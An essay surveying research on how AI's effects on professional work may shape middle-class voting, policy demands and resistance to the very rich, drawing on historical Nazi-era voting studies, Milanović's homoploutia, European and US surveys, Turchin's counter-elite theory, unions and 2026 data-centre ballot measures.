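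Nobody polled German voters at the time, so historians have to infer how each group voted from local results and the census. The Nazis won 37 percent of the vote in July 1932. If a district had that result and a quarter of its voters were salaried employees, the Nazis could have won all of the employees and 16 percent of everyone else, or none of the employees and 49 percent of everyone else. Historians can narrow this range only by comparing many districts with different mixes of people, and they still have to make assumptions about how similar the same group was in different places.

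Modern studies of this kind do not support the standard explanation. Jürgen Falter, in *Hitlers Wähler* (1991), found no sign that salaried employees were more likely than the average German to vote Nazi. Thomas Childers, in *The Nazi Voter* (1983), found only a weak connection between salaried employment and Nazi voting, and stronger ones for shopkeepers, artisans, farmers and civil servants. In the big cities that Richard Hamilton examined in *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982), the Nazis generally did best in the wealthiest districts. Religion mattered more than any of these occupations, since Protestants were about twice as likely as Catholics to vote Nazi.

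Gary King and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the unemployed turned disproportionately to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people who had become poorer in the Depression but were at little risk of unemployment, such as self-employed shopkeepers and small farmers.

The salaried middle class was therefore divided and voted much like the country as a whole. Since more than a third of voters chose the Nazis that year, it did little to defend democracy. The results also cast doubt on the idea that owning a little property makes people moderate. Shopkeepers and farmers were much closer than clerks to Aristotle's moderate citizen and Moore's independent bourgeois, yet they were more likely than clerks to vote for Hitler. Many were heavily in debt, so they may have been less independent than they looked.

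Losing office work doesn't always push people to the right. The historian Jürgen Kocka compared German salaried employees with American ones, who went through the same Depression but turned to the far right much less. He thought Americans were less attached to the idea of white-collar workers as a separate and higher class. They could also vote for Franklin Roosevelt, who promised help and attacked concentrated wealth in the same speeches.

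### Managers who became owners

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would replace the rich. He argued that large companies had become too complicated for their owners to run, so managers made all the important decisions while the owners lived at leisure. Milanović (2024) explains in *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* that Burnham also thought owners had failed at their own job, because they had left millions of people unemployed and huge sums of money idle. Burnham thought the state would have to take over the companies and appoint managers to run them. Those managers would become the ruling class, which he defined as the group that controls production and takes a privileged share of the output. He saw the Soviet Union as the first such society and believed that Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and New Deal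 America were following it.

Private ownership survived, and by the 1980s American politics celebrated it. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman write that Burnham was right to ask who controls production but got the answer wrong. The managers "rose *into* capital" by becoming rich owners themselves, rather than overthrowing capital.

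Milanović calls the result homoploutia, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". The homoploutic are people in the top tenth of the population by income from work, by income from capital and by total income. In the United States they make up about 30 percent of the top tenth, or 3 percent of the population. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, only about 1 percent of people would be in the top tenth for both. In Mexico the overlap is less than 1 percent, because the rich there mostly don't work for a wage, and well-paid doctors and lawyers own too little capital.

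Milanović (2025) reports that the share of the American top tenth who are homoploutic, meaning they have high incomes from both capital and labor, has grown from a fifth in the 1980s to almost a third. He and Yonatan Berman estimate that this increase accounts for about 20 percent of the rise in income inequality since 1980. Nobody knows yet how many of these people inherited their capital and how many saved it from high salaries.

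According to Milanović, this elite is unusually secure because its members still have their salaries if the stock market falls and their investments if they lose their jobs. They also tend to think they deserve everything they have, because they worked hard for their salaries and forget about their capital income. Both points suggest they would side with the very rich. *The 9.9 Percent Is the New American Aristocracy*, an essay in The Atlantic, describes the well-off families just below the top as looking up at the richest 0.1 percent with "a mixture of awe, envy, and eagerness to obey".

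The homoploutic class earns less from capital than the theory suggests. In the essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Milanović and Gilman put the class's average capital income at $20,548 a person, or about $82,000 for a family of four. At a 4 percent return, the family would need investments of about $2 million to earn that much. Sergey Brin's fortune is over 100,000 times as large. The richest 1 percent of Americans by capital income receive an average of almost $100,000 a person from capital, or about $400,000 for a family of four.

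Suppose AI lowers professional salaries by 10 percent and raises capital income by 20 percent. The table applies these changes to the lawyer's family described earlier and to two richer families with invented salaries.

| Family | Salaries | Capital income | Change in salaries | Change in capital income | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's family | $200,000 | Almost none | −$20,000 | Almost none | −$20,000 |
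| Average homoploutic family | $300,000 | $82,000 | −$30,000 | +$16,400 | −$13,600 |
| Family in the top 1 percent by capital income | $400,000 | $400,000 | −$40,000 | +$80,000 | +$40,000 |

The average homoploutic family loses money even though its investments do well. It would gain only if its capital income rose by more than 3.7 percent for every 1 percent that its salaries fell. If the job disappeared, $82,000 a year in capital income would not replace a $300,000 salary. These families may be safe from an ordinary recession, but a lasting fall in the value of professional work would hurt most of them.

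Their interests also depend on the issue. A higher tax on all dividends would cost the average homoploutic family money, which gives it a reason to join the very rich in opposing it. A tax on fortunes above $1 billion would cost the family nothing directly and might spare it a tax increase. Winters showed that in the 1920s the richest Americans got their taxes cut at the expense of the affluent people just below them.

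An essay in the policy journal American Affairs argues that the important conflict between capital and labour is now within the managerial elite. When capital earns more than work, even very well-paid employees fall behind the largest owners. The essay adds that professionals, unlike the working class, can still wield political power, and that nobody can wield it without them. If so, a few disaffected senior professionals might do more to restrain the very rich than many disaffected clerks.

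Giving employees shares is a good way to prevent such disaffection. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Almost all the staff took the side that protected their shares, though money may not have been their main reason, since many also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

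### Losing an ally or losing a critic

If top professionals are allies of the very rich, AI could weaken oligarchy by turning them against the rich. Tax lawyers, wealth managers and lobbyists would have less reason to defend a system that no longer paid them well. Large fortunes might also become harder to justify. A surgeon who owns shares can justify her wealth by saying that she studied for fifteen years, but someone who lives entirely on the profits of AI can't. Burnham thought managers would rule because nobody else could run large companies, but that reason no longer holds if software can run them.

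However, the very rich would still get professional services even if they lost professionals as allies. An AI system that drafts trusts and finds deductions does the same work as the tax lawyer it replaced, and nothing would lead it to work against its clients. They would lose the lawyer's vote, donations and standing in the community, though. Latin America also suggests that the very rich can do well without a large class of professional allies who share their wealth. Mexico, Brazil, Peru and Colombia have few people who are rich from both work and capital, yet their economic elites have long been powerful.

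The opposite argument concerns professionals such as teachers, reporters, academics, public defenders and junior officials, who have little capital and don't work for the very rich. Kurzman and Leahey's results suggest that educated people have helped to bring about democracy, and these professionals have the fewest reasons among the educated to protect large fortunes. If AI replaced them, the very rich would lose critics. Some of these professions are more exposed than others, though. Orr and colleagues found that journalism was among the college majors most exposed to AI and education among the least, so newspapers may lose staff while schools keep theirs. AI also makes the remaining critics more productive, since one reporter can now search thousands of company filings in an afternoon.

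So far AI has reduced the number of professionals who might oppose the very rich more than the number who might side with them. Employers have mostly kept experienced professionals, those most likely to own substantial investments. The graduates whom companies no longer hire have hardly any capital, and they never get the salaries and shares that might have tied them to the owners. Some may still become critics, or even form a counter-elite that organises against the people in charge, but they will be outside the professions, without the access to files and decisions that made Deltour and Littlejohn dangerous.

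That would change if AI began to replace senior staff as well. Most homoploutic families would then lose more in salary than they gained from their investments, and the very rich would face opponents with savings, connections and detailed knowledge of how to shield large fortunes from tax. Owners could prevent this by giving senior staff enough shares to make up for lower salaries. In the table's example, the average homoploutic family would need another $13,600 a year, which at a 4 percent return means about $340,000 in shares. An AI company could easily afford that for a few thousand key people, but doing the same for a million families would cost $340 billion.

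## How workers exposed to AI vote and what they ask for

Earlier automation pushed some of the workers it threatened towards the radical right. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) estimated how exposed individual voters in 13 western European countries were to industrial robots between 1999 and 2015. More exposed voters were more likely to support radical parties of both left and right, but the effect was considerably larger on the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Thomas Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in three countries, and concluded that a sense of slipping behind other groups, more than poverty, drew routine workers to right-wing populists. Researchers at the time thought graduates benefited from new technology, and most graduates voted for mainstream parties.

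AI affects graduates' work too. "Middle class" here means people who have degrees or work in the white-collar occupations where AI is most useful. Researchers studying how these people vote have found shifts to the mainstream right, the populist right and the left.

### Where the votes go

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses surveys and an experiment in Western Europe, Lall (2026) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without making their jobs much less secure. People who expect their incomes to rise have more to lose from redistribution and less need of it. If Lall is right, professionals exposed to AI are for now closer to allies of the very rich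 on taxes than to opponents.

Padilla, in *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support radical right parties. Padilla used three rounds of the European Social Survey, covering 26 countries, and measured exposure by comparing what AI patents describe with the tasks in each occupation. The analysis suggests that these workers blamed immigration for the effects of technology on their work and had lost trust in politics. Professionals who blame immigrants put no pressure on the owners of AI companies. The results fit earlier research by Nicole Wu (2022), who found that workers often blame trade and immigration for insecurity that automation causes.

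Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used a survey of people's own fears rather than scores for their occupations. The OECD ran the survey in 27 countries in October and November 2022, and Knotz analysed the 23,420 respondents who were working or meant to work. It asked how likely they thought it was that within five years their job would be "replaced by a robot, computer software, an algorithm, or artificial intelligence". About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought it likely. Graduates who thought so were about three percentage points more likely than other graduates to intend to vote for a populist or radical right party, after adjusting for income, age, industry and other differences. They were also about two points less likely to support a left party, though that difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. People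 without degrees showed no clear pattern.

A three-point rise among a third of graduates adds only about one point to the populist right's share of the graduate vote. If every graduate came to feel vulnerable and reacted in the same way, that share would rise by another two points. That could decide a close election, but most graduates would still vote as they do now. Knotz also surveyed people only once, so a gloomy temperament might explain both the fear and the vote. His decision to count the US Republicans as a populist right party and the British Conservatives as a mainstream one looks debatable, but the results hardly changed when he classified them differently or left either country out.

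In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared US counties in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 and found that AI helped the Democrats. They measured the share of labour market tightness (vacancies per unemployed person) that comes from AI jobs. To separate the effect of AI from other local changes, they combined the surge in AI hiring after ChatGPT's release with each county's existing mix of occupations. A rise of one standard deviation in the measure increased the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. These gains are relative to how the Democrats, who lost the 2024 election, would otherwise have done in those counties.

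Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons. Moderate voters saw a strong local economy and rewarded President Joe Biden's party. AI jobs also attracted graduates, who already leaned Democratic, so some Democratic votes only moved from one county to another. Neither reason involves professionals turning against wealth. If the first is right, an AI boom under a Republican president should help the Republicans.

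The effect also looks too large for the new jobs alone to have caused it. An increase of one standard deviation is only about 0.1 percent of vacancies. In a county with 2,000 vacancies and 50,000 voters, that would be two more AI jobs, while 3.4 points would be 1,700 votes. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for robots, import competition, Covid and local economic change, but AI vacancies may still be a sign that a place was prospering for other reasons.

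Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, studied British students, who are closer to the graduates whom employers have stopped hiring. The panel questioned the same people repeatedly between 2017 and 2024, so Inglese could compare each student's answers with their earlier ones. For each of 18 fields of study, Inglese worked out which occupations people tend to enter, how exposed those occupations are to AI, and how vacancies in them changed.

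Students in more exposed fields moved slightly left. On a five-point scale of support for redistribution, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a rise of at most 0.019, about the same as one student in fifty moving up by one point. A second analysis, comparing fields before and after ChatGPT's release, gave effects of 0.022 and 0.026 with two of three exposure measures and almost no effect with the other. Support for Reform UK, the country's main radical right party, did not change detectably. Support for Labour rose by one point in only one of the six tests. The shift in attitudes is fairly consistent in direction but too small to notice in an election.

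| Study | People and period | What counts as exposure | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lall | Workers in Western Europe | AI exposure of the occupation | More mainstream right, less redistribution |
| Padilla | 26 European countries, about 2016 to 2022 | Overlap between AI patents and the occupation's tasks | More radical right |
| Knotz | Graduates in 27 countries, late 2022 | Expecting technology to replace one's job | About 3 points more populist right |
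| Antoniades and colleagues | US counties, 2020 to 2024 | AI's share of local demand for workers | 3.4 points more Democratic |
| Inglese | British students, 2017 to 2024 | Exposure and vacancies in the occupations a field leads to | Slightly more redistribution, little change in votes |

### Why the results conflict

These studies define "exposure" quite differently. In the American study, a county is exposed if AI is creating jobs there, while in Knotz's, a person is exposed if they expect to be replaced. The two groups would be unlikely to vote alike, so the difference in definitions explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings.

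Occupation scores also don't distinguish work that AI will take over from work that AI will improve. One widely used score, which Inglese reproduces, ranks psychologists, lawyers and university teachers among the twenty most exposed occupations, and roofers and bricklayers among the least exposed, but employers may still want to hire psychologists. The choice of score can also reverse a profession's position. Orr and colleagues, for example, placed education among the college majors least exposed to AI.

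Another paper by Knotz, *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, tries to fix this by adding a measure of complementarity, meaning how far AI supports the person doing a job instead of replacing them. In the European Social Survey, high exposure combined with high complementarity was associated with less support for redistribution and for right-wing populists, the same pattern Lall found. High complementarity without exposure was associated with more support for both. So the contented workers in Lall's data may mostly be people whose jobs AI makes more productive. The first association has weakened over the past two decades, perhaps because exposed workers have become less confident of gaining from AI, but the surveys can't show why.

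The results also depend on whether a researcher compares occupations or individuals. Suppose an exposed occupation has 100 workers. Thirty fear for their jobs, which makes each of them three percentage points more likely to vote for the populist right, and seventy expect to gain, which makes each of them three points less likely to do so. Average support for the populist right in the occupation then falls by 1.2 points. A researcher comparing occupations would conclude, like Lall, that exposure reduces support for populists, while one comparing frightened workers with confident ones would conclude, like Knotz, that exposure increases it, and both would be right. If sixty workers were frightened instead of thirty, average support would rise by 0.6 points, even though fear and confidence still had the same effect on each worker's vote.

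This arithmetic doesn't explain why Lall and Padilla disagree, because both compared occupations. Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement, since Padilla's 26 countries include many outside Western Europe. Patents may also capture different technology from the other scores. Companies patent machine vision and process control for factories, so a patent-based measure could give more weight to technicians and machine operators, who resemble the routine workers that robots affected. The obvious test would be to run both measures on the same voters, but nobody has published that comparison.

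The dates also matter because Padilla's surveys and Knotz's 2022 survey ended before or around the time ChatGPT appeared, when "AI" at work mostly meant software that ranked loan applications or sorted documents. In a more recent survey of the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in mid-2026, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found no clear link between expecting AI to replace one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

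### Who expects to gain and who expects to lose

If expectations drive the vote, it matters how many workers expect to gain or lose from AI. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found in a representative British survey that 10 percent of workers expected to gain from AI in their own jobs and 24 percent expected to lose. These expectations were related to experts' exposure scores, but also to education, gender, age and public or private sector employment. A score based on occupation alone therefore misclassifies many people.

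Expected winners and losers in Britain differed on immigration and on spending on education and training, but they supported redistribution to a similar degree. That similarity fits poorly with Lall's explanation, in which people want less redistribution because they expect to gain. It also fits poorly with the hope that fear of AI alone will create a majority for taxing the rich.

Americans seem more hopeful than Britons. In EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 31 percent called AI an opportunity that could improve their career or job satisfaction, 24 percent called it a threat, the same share as in Britain, and 38 percent expected little effect. The larger share of optimists may come partly from the question's mention of job satisfaction, since people can enjoy using a tool that doesn't raise their pay.

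The polling company Ipsos asked 1,533 Americans in the workforce in June 2026 both about AI in general and about their own jobs. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) presents the results. The organisation campaigns against economic inequality and chose which results to stress, but the contrast between the two kinds of answer is large. About two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse, by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and this hardly varied with income or education. When the question was about their own jobs, the better-off were far more cheerful:

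| Group | View of AI's effect on their own job |
|---|---|
| College graduates | 46 percent expect it to help them and improve the job |
| Earning more than $100,000 | About 40 percent expect the same |
| High school education | 19 percent expect the same |
| Earning less than $50,000 | More than 20 percent expect a worse job, and another 10 percent expect AI to replace it |
| High-wage workers | 5 percent expect AI to replace their job |

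Exposure scores give roughly the opposite ranking, so the graduates may be wrong about their prospects. But their confidence is consistent with what has happened to experienced professionals so far.

In the same poll, 51 percent of workers said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6 percent said workers would get most or all of the benefits. The belief that owners will take the gains from AI is therefore already common among people who don't fear for themselves, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to want anything from the government.

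### Asking for restriction instead of redistribution

Surveys and experiments suggest that professionals who feel threatened support protection for their jobs more reliably than redistribution in general. In research by Marius Busemeyer and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Knotz, graduates who felt vulnerable to technology were more favourable than other graduates to unemployment benefits and taxes on robots, and less favourable to education and training. Their preferences had come to resemble those of threatened workers without degrees. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that people who expect trouble soon prefer help that is certain and immediate, while retraining takes years and may not work.

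Survey answers can't show that feeling threatened by technology caused a person's policy preferences, so several researchers have created a sense of threat in experiments. Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022) gave people information about the risks of new technology. This increased support for slowing the technology down, but not for compensating those who lose out.

A later experiment, *What If You See It?* (Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, 2025), made the threat much more concrete by showing workers videos of a language model performing the task they did most often in their own occupation. According to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the videos affected support for restricting the technology, through AI regulation or a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This is the best available test of how people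 react when they see AI doing their work, because the videos showed workers their own task and were assigned at random. But it measures an immediate reaction, and workers may feel differently after a year of working beside the system.

Golin and Rauh got a different result when they instead told workers the estimated probability that people in their occupation would lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted, mostly among those who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. Workers also said they were more likely to join a union, but they weren't more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. The results may differ because a probability of losing a job leads people to think about insurance, while a video of a machine doing the job leads them to think about stopping the machine. No experiment has compared the two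 directly. Baobao Zhang (2022) also gave people information about automation risks, which changed their beliefs about the risks but not the policies they wanted, so information alone doesn't reliably change policy preferences.

Using AI seems to have almost the opposite effect to watching it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 British adults of working age in July 2023 and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was no more afraid than the other group of losing their jobs to technology. They thought better of AI and were less likely to want the government to limit it. Yet they supported more generous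 social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

Haslberger and colleagues explain this as concern for other people. Someone who finds that ChatGPT makes office work easier may feel safe personally but realise what it could do to less adaptable workers, and want the government to look after them. The explanation is plausible and fits the Ipsos poll, in which well-off workers worried more about work in general than about their own. But Haslberger and colleagues developed it as an alternative to their registered predictions that using AI would make people more fearful and more hostile to it. All the participants also had ChatGPT accounts at a time when most people had never used it. These early users had good reason to think they were ahead of everyone else, but by late 2026 that advantage has mostly gone.

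The British experiment resembled augmentation, since participants used the AI themselves and got credit for the result. People watching the videos saw a machine do their main task without them, which is closer to substitution. If both results hold up, how employers introduce AI will influence what professionals ask for. Employees who are given AI to work with may oppose restrictions on it and support a better safety net, while those shown what AI can do alone may want the government to restrict it.

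Well-paid people have good reason to want restrictions on AI more than redistribution. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefit, usually for no more than half a year. For the lawyer on $150,000 described earlier, that would replace less than a sixth of the lost salary while it lasted. Even a much more generous benefit would leave a large gap, and the lawyer would pay taxes to fund that benefit while employed. A rule that a qualified person must approve every contract protects the whole salary at no cost to the lawyer.

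Demands to restrict AI also conflict more directly with what AI owners want than demands for higher benefits do. A lawyer who wants strict rules on AI opposes the industry's network Leading the Future, whatever the lawyer thinks of taxes. People who would never vote for a wealth tax could therefore still help check the very rich. But they would do so on only one issue, and the poor may not side with professionals on it. A rule that keeps lawyers employed also keeps legal advice expensive, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer would probably prefer the software.

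### Professionals who have lost their jobs

Almost all of this research measures how exposed people's jobs are or what they expect to happen. No published study tracks how politics changed among a substantial group of professionals who lost their jobs to AI, partly because there are still few such people. If one worker in 200 had lost a professional job to AI, the Ipsos sample would contain about eight of them.

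Among unemployed Americans in the poll, 41 percent said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27 percent of people with jobs, and 17 percent said the effect was very negative, compared with 8 percent. If about one in twenty of the people polled was unemployed, the 41 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the unemployed had probably lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, and an opinion about AI's effects isn't a political preference.

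Linking surveys to employers may provide better data. Kurer and Allardice, in *Political Implications of Firm-Level Exposure to Automation*, use online job advertisements to identify which Swiss firms are adopting AI, and link those firms to a household panel that records political participation and voting. This would show whether people's politics change when their own employer adopts AI, which can't be learned from a score based on occupation.

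Until such results arrive, older research on job loss is the best guide. Yotam Margalit (2013) used repeated surveys of the same Americans from 2007 to 2011, through the financial crisis, and found that losing a job made people much more favourable to welfare spending. The change was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, and it faded as people found work again. On this evidence, a professional who lost a job to AI and soon found another would become more supportive of welfare spending only for a short time. The change might last longer if AI had eliminated the occupation.

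Swedish evidence suggests that graduates don't react to insecurity as less skilled workers do. Sirus Dehdari (2022) found that layoff notices among low-skilled, Swedish-born workers increased votes for the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party. In survey data, low-skilled people who thought they might become unemployed were more likely to vote for that party, but high-skilled people with the same worry were less likely to. This contradicts Knotz's result for graduates. However, Dehdari studied only one country, and the survey question covered unemployment from any cause. Fear of technology may affect votes differently from fear of a recession.

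Researchers who interviewed unemployed professionals at length found more self-blame than rebellion. In *Falling from Grace* (1988), the anthropologist Katherine Newman compared managers who had lost their jobs with air traffic controllers whom President Ronald Reagan had fired for striking in 1981. The managers believed that business rewards merit, so many concluded that they must have failed. The controllers had lost their jobs together in a public dispute, and they blamed the government. In *A Company of One* (2011), Carrie Lane studied technology workers in Dallas who lost their jobs after the internet boom collapsed. Many thought of themselves as small businesses that had lost a client, and they expected little from employers or the state.

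This self-blame isn't universal among educated people. In *Flawed System/Flawed Self* (2013), Ofer Sharone found that white-collar job seekers in the United States tended to blame themselves, while those in Israel tended to blame the system. He traced the difference to hiring. American employers looked for personal chemistry, so rejection felt personal, while Israeli employers screened by formal requirements, so rejection seemed arbitrary. If AI eliminated thousands of similar jobs at once, and everyone knew why, professionals would have less reason to blame themselves and would be in a position more like that of the air traffic controllers.

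People who never got a professional job may react in yet another way, and so far they are the larger group. Kurer and Briitta van Staalduinen (2022) used German data to estimate the occupational status people could expect from their family background. Those who had fallen short of it were less likely to support mainstream parties, even if they were not poor. An American accounting graduate who ends up working in a shop has fallen short in the same way. Inglese's British students had moved only slightly by 2024, but most had not yet spent long looking for work.

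## Whether discontent becomes organised opposition

Discontent in the middle class, meaning here people who do professional work or trained for it, does not constrain the very rich until somebody organises it, a party takes it up, and a vote or a law changes something. By late 2026 Americans had done this against data centres, but mostly over water, noise and electricity bills. Professionals worried about their jobs had organised much less.

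### Turchin's counter-elites

Peter Turchin, a scientist who applies mathematical models to history, has the best-known theory of how frustrated graduates become dangerous to a government. In an essay on ChatGPT, he says he thinks workers whose pay has stagnated can't overturn a government alone, and mostly end up voting for populists. Universities turn out more people with advanced degrees than there are elite positions, which he calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out become counter-elites, who use their skills and connections to organise the angry public against the people in power.

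Turchin expects AI to create many more counter-elites, and worries most about lawyers. A law degree is the surest route to political office for Americans who aren't super-wealthy, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries for law graduates fall into two clusters, with about a quarter near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Many graduates owe $160,000 or more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, and predicts a huge shock to society within about a decade.

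In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin turned the theory into an index by multiplying three quantities: the public's readiness to mobilise, competition for elite positions, and the state's financial weakness. Readiness to mobilise rises when wages fall behind output per person and when more of the population is young and urban. Because the quantities are multiplied, if one is close to zero, the others hardly matter. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises wages outside knowledge work by 34 percent and output by 32 percent, so electricians and nurses would keep pace with the economy. Many lawyers and other professionals would be frustrated, but they might lack the public anger they would need under Turchin's theory.

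The list of famous lawyers is weak evidence. Lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, including those revolutionaries overthrow, so a fair test would compare countries that have a surplus of lawyers with countries that don't. When a reader objected that the essay's salary data were old, Turchin replied that the two clusters still exist and that the upper one is shrinking. But the United States still has roughly 4 lawyers per 1,000 people (about 1.3 million for a population of 340 million), so the surplus he described stopped growing around 2010. About 93 percent of 2024 law graduates had jobs within ten months.

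Another reader pointed out that the country has no large generation of angry young people and no revolutionary story to inspire them. Turchin agreed about the young people, whose numbers peaked in the late 2010s, but thinks this matters less than other causes. The sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose work on revolutions Turchin cites, has since written that he understated the role of ideology. People take risks when they believe their rulers are unjust and that change can succeed, and hardship alone doesn't give them that belief.

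The historical data are a more serious problem. Turchin writes that societies with many frustrated elites have usually ended up with a revolution, a civil war or both, and cites Seshat, a databank of past societies that he helped to found. In 2021 he and his co-authors retracted a *Nature* paper based on Seshat, after critics showed that its result depended on treating missing records as evidence that something had not existed. That paper was about religion, so the retraction doesn't refute his theory of counter-elites, but the same gaps in the records could affect any claim about what "usually" happened. In his favour, Turchin correctly predicted in 2010 that the United States would become less stable over the next decade, though this is only one success and other theories could explain it too.

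Turchin's theory also implies that counter-elites may not restrain oligarchy even if they win. They wanted elite positions and didn't get them, so they may take the places of those they remove. Lenin and Castro dispossessed the rich and then ruled without free elections. When a reader asked whether a reformer who wanted to tax the rich could still come to power lawfully in the United States, Turchin pointed to the Progressive and New Deal eras. Roosevelt and his advisers were also members of the elite who turned against concentrated wealth, but they had to keep winning elections.

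### From opinion to a signature

Far more people want politicians to act on AI than will sign a petition asking them to. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who saw no political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey, willing respondents could click through to a real petition on Change.org. Only about 3 percent of the sample signed, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

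The polling company would not let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so some people may have lost interest by the time they reached it. Battiston and colleagues estimate that a similar response from the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. But the survey put the petition in front of every willing respondent, which no campaign can do for a whole country.

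The other respondents first read a statement by a fictional politician. A pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but this effect had gone when the researchers questioned some of the same people again about two months later. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. Optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements did so, and an opposition movement is unlikely to use them.

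The people who did sign were moderate. Of the signatures, 52 percent went to a petition for both promoting AI and protecting workers, 36 percent to one only for protecting workers, and 12 percent to one only for promoting AI. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why populist parties, which look for issues that anger and divide the public, have left the subject alone. The survey is two years old, and Americans have had more reason to be angry about AI since then.

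### What parties propose

Party politicians mostly talk about how to get more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Using a language model checked against human coders, they identified 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work. These speeches roughly tripled as a share of the total, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

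Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent involved investing in AI or helping organisations adopt it, 21.8 percent regulating or restricting it, and 20.6 percent training. Compensation for workers, such as unemployment benefits or a shorter working week, made up only 2.3 percent. Parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as a threat:

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
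|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches that took a view | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Adoption |
| Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats | Mostly an opportunity | Adoption |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Adoption |

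The radical right's position on AI matters because Knotz and Padilla found that some workers who feel threatened by technology, or whose jobs are exposed to AI, move towards these parties. A graduate who votes for the radical right out of fear of AI usually helps elect politicians who want more AI. That vote may hurt the governing parties without harming the owners of AI companies.

Professionals who want restrictions on AI have a somewhat better chance of being heard than those who want compensation. When speakers called for regulation, their most common subject was copyright and protection for creative work and the media (36 percent), ahead of safeguards against job losses (27 percent). Musicians, authors and publishers have long-established associations that lobby for them, while analysts and junior programmers mostly don't, which may partly explain why politicians talk less about their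 problems.

What parties say in speeches may not become law. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government are more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, so some critics may soften once they take office. Parties could also change course quickly if many more people lost their jobs. They may have proposed little compensation so far because there have been few people to compensate.

### Professional unions

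Unions can turn a complaint about AI into a binding rule without waiting for a political party to act. Their clearest successes have been in entertainment and the media. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. In 2025, video-game performers ended a strike of almost eleven months after companies agreed to get their consent before making AI copies of their voices and movements. Journalists at the news company Politico didn't have to strike, because their union had already negotiated rules on AI. Later that year, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken their contract by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised.

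Few of the professionals most exposed to AI could do the same. In the United States, only 1 or 2 percent of workers in finance, insurance, and professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with about a third in education, one of the least exposed fields on Orr and colleagues' measure. American labour law also gives managers and supervisors no protected right to form a union, so employers could fire middle managers for trying. In Sweden, by contrast, nearly three-quarters of white-collar workers are union members, so the rise in white-collar unemployment there affects people who already have a union to bargain for them.

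Even a strong union does little for the people AI has hurt most so far, because they are graduates who haven't been hired and unions bargain for their members. A contract that protects existing staff could also make employers more reluctant to hire beginners.

### The votes against data centres

Opponents of data centres have an easier task than professionals, because a building has a fixed location and a local government can refuse it. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The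 industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

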